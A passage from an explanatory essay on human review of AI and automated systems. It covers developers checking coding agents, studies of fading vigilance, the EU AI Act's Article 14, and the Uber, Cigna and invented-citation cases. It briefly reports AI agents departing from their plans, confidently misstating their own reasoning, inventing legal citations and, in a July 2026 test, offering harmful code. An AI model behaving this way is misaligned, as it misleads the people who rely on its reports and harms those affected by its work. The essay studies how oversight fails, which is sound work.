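Some developers set limits before giving the agent a task. One engineering manager kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another developer kept a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent, and considered it his most important asset. Others used the default settings.

Developers also planned the work together with the agent. One began doing this after an agent he had left to work alone made a technical decision in one part of the project, forgot it, and made a different one hours later, leaving "a hodgepodge of a project". He now settles the requirements and a detailed plan before the agent writes any code. The difficulty is knowing how much to spell out. If a developer describes a trip from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write code for exactly that trip, whereas a good programmer would make the length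 of the stop adjustable.

Very few developers watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers mostly assigned small tasks that took a minute or less. Those who noticed trouble usually did so from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting the agent midway did not work, so he would stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

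Participants talked most about reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues in meetings relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would use afterwards. She later found that even changing a font size took quite a while, because she had to understand code she hadn't written. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

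Wiener advised people to do some of their checking before the machine starts, as developers do when they set limits and plan. However, the interviewers asked separately about what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four categories partly reflect the interview questions. Developers who assign tasks lasting hours may have to watch the agent more than these participants did.

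### Shortcuts and how they fail

Nobody has time to review everything an agent produces, so the participants took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One read the plan and the final result and said he didn't care what the agent did in between. But an agent may depart from its plan or follow it badly. Suppose the plan is to "remove duplicate customers" and the agent matches customers by name. If two different customers are called Maria Silva, it will delete one of their records, and the plan will still look right. Another participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it always sounded confident.

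Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the designer wanted. That is very hard to guarantee. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes an example, built for an experiment, in which an agent's code adds up a customer's charges but ignores refunds. If a customer pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but this code gives $50. A test that includes only approved and cancelled charges will pass. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it may overlook refunds in both.

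A third shortcut was to skim. One developer looked over the names and inputs of each block of code to see whether the block was needed, and compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them. This can reveal an unnecessary block or a change that contradicts the explanation, but it would probably miss the refund error, which is a wrong calculation inside a sensibly named block.

Finally, some developers trusted the agent most when they were working with something unfamiliar, where they were least able to notice its mistakes. One said of a code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line but admitted he couldn't judge Go code.

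One participant gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of tasks. But if they learned the same mistakes from similar training material, both could be wrong on nearly 10%, and checking that they agree would barely reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

### What makes people check less

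Two studies from October 2026 examined when people reduce their checking. Dissanayake and colleagues, including Pattie Maes, who advocated software agents in the 1997 debates, interviewed eight students and four working professionals about times they had accepted an AI system's output without evaluating it carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

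People in both studies checked less when little was at stake. One of the professionals would not use AI output directly for high-value work but readily accepted it for unimportant tasks. Being able to undo a mistake also mattered. A software practitioner relied on backups and Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, to recover from the agent's errors.

Practitioners could drop these distinctions under time pressure. One who had three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." This practitioner would have the agent generate the code, test whether it worked and ship it.

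Past success reduced checking more gradually. One person examined the AI system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped. A practitioner who had worried about permission requests found them all rather similar and "stopped caring". In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. A graduate student said that people who don't use AI will fall behind those who do. Another graduate student felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

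Others felt that close checking defeated the purpose of using an agent. One complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Another said that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. The survey suggests that such views are common, though far from universal:

| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
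| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Take less care over them than they used to | 33.6% |
| Take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning, or none, because of time, fatigue or overload | 42.1% |

### Noticing that the checking has stopped

Some people know when they have stopped checking, but others may not. One student told Dissanayake and colleagues that failing to check was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another thought they might not realise they had stopped when they were very busy. A third noticed only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, which the student said "snapped me out of it".

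Dissanayake and colleagues then tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, whose code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault in two, and a hidden fault in two. The code with hidden faults passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. After each task, participants rated how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

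Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks they did not fix, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault. They checked beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. So a participant who missed the refund error could truthfully say that they had checked.

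An obvious fault may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one with an obvious fault, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and some hidden faults were much harder to find than others, so these results justify a larger study but aren't a reliable measure of how quickly caution fades.

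### Surveys outside software

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real uses and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

More than a third of participants (114) said they compared an answer with outside sources, and 23 said they looked up the sources the AI system had cited. One job seeker visited a company's website and found that the position the system had listed did not exist.

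People who were more confident in the AI system's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it. Lee and colleagues accounted for the type of task and people's general trust in AI, but the survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. For example, someone who knows from experience that a system rewords emails well has good reason both to trust it and to give the result less thought. Participants also saw examples of critical thinking before they answered, which may have helped them recognise it or encouraged them to claim it.

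Lee and colleagues recruited participants through a paid research website, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) used a more representative sample for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. In May 2025, they surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, matched to census figures for age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and household income. Three of the five researchers worked for Google, which makes generative AI products.

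People answered an open question about whether they checked the results, and if so, why and how. About as many people answered it as said they used generative AI. Of the 890 people whose answers were usable, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% described checking rarely or never. Some did not check because they used AI only for fun, or because they used it to be quick and checking added a step. Others trusted the system, in one case "because it has access to the entire internet".

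Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves time, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this may miss errors that are hard to spot. Respondents also disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to double-check, though some wanted instructions for doing so, which the line under ChatGPT's text box does not include.

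### Carelessness or a sensible use of time

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend developers' shortcuts as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They appeal to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Vasconcelos and colleagues weigh the time and effort of a check against its expected benefit, which supports this defence. Correcting a mistake is worth less when little is at stake or the user can undo it. A deadline makes it harder to spare time for checking, and a record of success suggests that errors are rare. On this view, the developer who lets an agent work unchecked on a demonstration is making a sensible choice.

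The weak point is the user's estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a user has seen an agent complete 20 tasks without a problem. An agent that makes a mistake in 14% of its tasks would have such a run about one time in 20, so the run does not rule out a fairly high error rate even if the user notices every mistake. If the user notices only 40% of mistakes, about the share of hidden faults that participants fixed in the experiment, an agent that makes a mistake in 35% of its tasks will look just as good, because the user will notice a mistake in only 14% of tasks. A user who then checks less will notice even fewer mistakes, and the agent will seem to be improving.

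A choice can also be sensible for the person who makes it and bad for someone else. The practitioner with the three-hour deadline finishes on time, but a customer may suffer from faults in the work. The student who fears falling behind faces the kind of competitive pressure Gwern described. Neither is being lazy, and telling them to pay more attention would not change the deadline or the competition.

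Most of the reasons people gave therefore do not amount to carelessness. Checking less is easiest to defend when someone has decided to do it, the work is easy to undo, and the same person would bear the consequences of a mistake. It is harder to defend when people do not notice they have stopped checking, or when they trust an agent because they cannot judge its work. The developer who released a feature in Go could reasonably have relied on a colleague who knew the language, but reading every line himself gave him less assurance than it seemed to.

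### What self-reports cannot settle

These studies do not establish how often people check. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so the wording of a question matters. The survey's respondents were also recruited through personal contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about agents.

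Answers about watching agents are just as hard to compare. Dhanorkar's participants rarely watched agents work, while 69.2% of Salerno's respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. Both can be true, since a person can step in occasionally without watching all the time. Interruptions were also fairly rare in Anthropic's records.

Asking people how they checked AI output on a particular occasion should give better answers than asking about their habits. Lee and colleagues did this, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) adapted their format to ask scientists how they decided that a recent AI output was acceptable. But people cannot describe a lapse they never noticed, and output they accepted may still have been wrong. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found a similar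 gap among university students. Although 91.6% endorsed verification, the students reported less progress in judging whether an answer was accurate.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness are somewhat useful for comparing one person's tasks, but much less useful for comparing people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 16 participants fixed one hidden fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they fixed the fault. Finding a fault may itself have made them feel thorough, but participants also gave higher ratings to tasks on which they had spent longer than usual. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend significantly more time on the tasks or run the code more often, so an employer could not use such ratings to identify the most careful reviewers.

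## Legal duties of human review and how review went in real cases

Some laws require employers to have human reviewers, even though employers may struggle to tell which reviewers are careful. One of the most far-reaching is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

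### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee the system must be able to:

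- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but it offers much less on whether overseers have the self-control and motivation to do the job. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that providers must enable awareness of automation bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness may also not be enough, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who had been warned about a biased system followed it about as often as others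 followed a fair one.

Article 14 sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A provider could supply a hiring tool with clear explanations, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and an employer could then give each recruiter 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court might decide that a recruiter with 72 seconds per application lacks the necessary support.

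The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds nothing if that person simply trusts the first. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can do a person serious harm.

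Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools. A week earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published a guideline on Article 14 before the Omnibus, but the Commission's updated text marks no changes to the article itself.

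### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that policymakers should stop relying on legal duties of human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and also considers other information.

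Green argues that none of the three approaches works reliably. An organisation can get around the first by having someone approve every result without looking. The second gives officials a power they often use badly. Police in London judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. For the third, meaningful involvement, he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

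Green's second argument is that a promise of human review makes a poor system easier to adopt. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this contradictory because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless. His objection is a little too strict, since a score can influence some sentences without having influenced this one. But he is right that the court was worried about the quality of the scores, which a judge's discretion does not improve.

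Review can also shift blame down to the people who operate a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to deploy such a system.

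He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before a public agency uses an algorithm for serious decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
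|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people and an algorithm to make decisions together would first have to show that this improved the decisions. He suggests testing the arrangement on members of the public, then on the professionals who would use it, and monitoring it after adoption. As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

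### The best defence of a review duty

Green's own article gives some of the best reasons for requiring review. Social workers, judges and benefits officers are supposed to treat people alike but also respond to individual circumstances. A program that applies fixed criteria can treat people alike, but it cannot adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors.

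A legal duty to review cases is also useful where the organisation that drops a check does not suffer from the resulting mistakes. If the law requires a proper review, an applicant or patient who did not get one has a legal right to enforce. A weak duty may give false comfort, but without any duty, a complaint that nobody looked at the case may have no legal force.

Green could reply that some systems would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. Accurate matches would not satisfy someone who objects to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance. That is a reason to have bans as well as review, but it does not show that review is useless where a system's purpose is acceptable. Green's demand for evidence is also compatible with a duty to review. The MASAI trial of breast screening was close to the kind of test he recommends, because it examined how radiologists and an AI system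 worked together.

The weaker part of his proposal is its default of leaving decisions to people when the evidence is unclear. He does not ask for the same proof that people decide well by themselves. If they decide badly, the delay harms those waiting for better decisions.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

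| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
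| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The system never identified the woman as someone walking across the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger by herself.

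The operator could have intervened. The street was lit, nothing blocked her view, and touching the brake or turning the wheel would have given her control at once. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely to be fatal. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for recording unusual events. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided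 the woman in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Operators had to watch for rare failures on a route they knew well. Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that people cannot keep up this kind of task for long. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. A camera filmed her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at her recordings before the crash. She had never been reprimanded, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

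The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Only the operator was charged, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

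### Claim denials at Cigna

The Tempe operator failed to watch a danger in clear view, whereas reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna apparently had very little information in front of them. Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing such rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

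A program called PXDX, far simpler than what people now call AI, compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that did not match the list went to one of the company's doctors for rejection. Internal documents showed that doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 rejections.

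One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, whereas five minutes each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years full-time. Nobody can exercise medical judgement in a second without the patient's records, even if a doctor could in principle disagree with the program. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

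Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that patients had already received treatment when their claims were reviewed, so nobody was denied care. The company would not answer detailed questions about the figures. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the system was used for quick rejections, though most of the former employees spoke anonymously. The documents do not show how many rejections were wrong.

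The case also shows that review can work. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of the deficiency. Then a doctor outside the company read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The outside doctor had the relevant information, the power to overturn the decision and no target to meet.

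Green objects that a right to later review leaves the work to the person harmed, and few patients take it on. Cigna itself expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. In May 2023, ProPublica reported, the chair of a House committee pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure and won about 80% of the time, so about 16% of all those refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the remaining refusals were probably sounder on average, but some were surely wrong.

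Two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025, the court dismissed part of the case and allowed part of it to continue, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file documents written with AI usually have far more time to review them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from other cases in a lawyer's opening brief were made up. Some of the cases did not discuss the subject he cited them for, and a few did not exist.

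The lawyer said he wrote the first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and ran the result through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it. California's rules normally allow weeks for such a brief, and he could have changed any word of it. Looking up 23 quotations at five minutes each would have taken about two hours.

The court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. His opponents had not noticed the false quotations either, and the court denied their request for legal costs partly because they had not alerted it to the problem. Fok and Weld's distinction applies here, since a citation is about as easy to verify as anything an AI system produces because it identifies the source to check, but a person still has to check it.

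The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By late 2025 it contained more than 500 cases worldwide, most of them from that year. Many involved people without a lawyer, who may not have known how to check a citation.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight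 447. The term fits a case only if the person had little control and took most of the blame.

The Tempe operator took all of the criminal blame, though she did have a good deal of control. She could have stopped the car, but she was watching a show. She had no say over the disabled automatic braking, the second that passed without an alert, or the removal of the second operator from the car. Elish's idea therefore fits how the law treated Uber better than it fits the operator's own conduct. Uber could also have predicted that one of its 254 operators in Tempe would eventually stop watching the road, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the ten months before March 2018. The NTSB's account seems the fairest, because it includes both her failure and the company's without using either to excuse the other.

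The reviewers at Cigna had little practical control, but they did not take most of the blame. Journalists named three of the doctors, while lawmakers, regulators and the lawsuit focused on the company. The doctors' signatures instead protected Cigna by making a matching program's output look like the medical judgement that state rules required, while patients bore the cost. This case is closer to Green's argument than to Elish's.

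The California lawyer fits the idea least well. He chose the tools, had time to check their work, and had a professional duty to do so. Companies selling chatbots that invent cases should arguably share the blame, but holding the person who signs responsible makes sense when that person can find the error in a few minutes, and much less sense when the reviewer has 1.2 seconds and no file.

### What case reports leave out

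In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of an open-source project refused harmful code that an AI agent had offered. Successes like this are rarely investigated, because accident investigators start with an accident, courts with a dispute, and journalists usually with a complaint.

Counting investigators' reports of failures does not show how often human checks fail. Suppose people review 1,000 harmful actions and stop 900, and investigators publish reports on 20 of the 100 that get through. A reader will see 20 failures and no successes, just as they would if reviewers had stopped only 100 and investigators had reported on 20 of the other 900. Charlotin's database has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI were accurate or how many false citations went unnoticed.

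Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. This does not mean that their operators were nearly always attentive, because most lapses do no harm and so go unreported. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the same operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was crossing, and investigators learned of this lapse only because they were examining the crash on the next lap.
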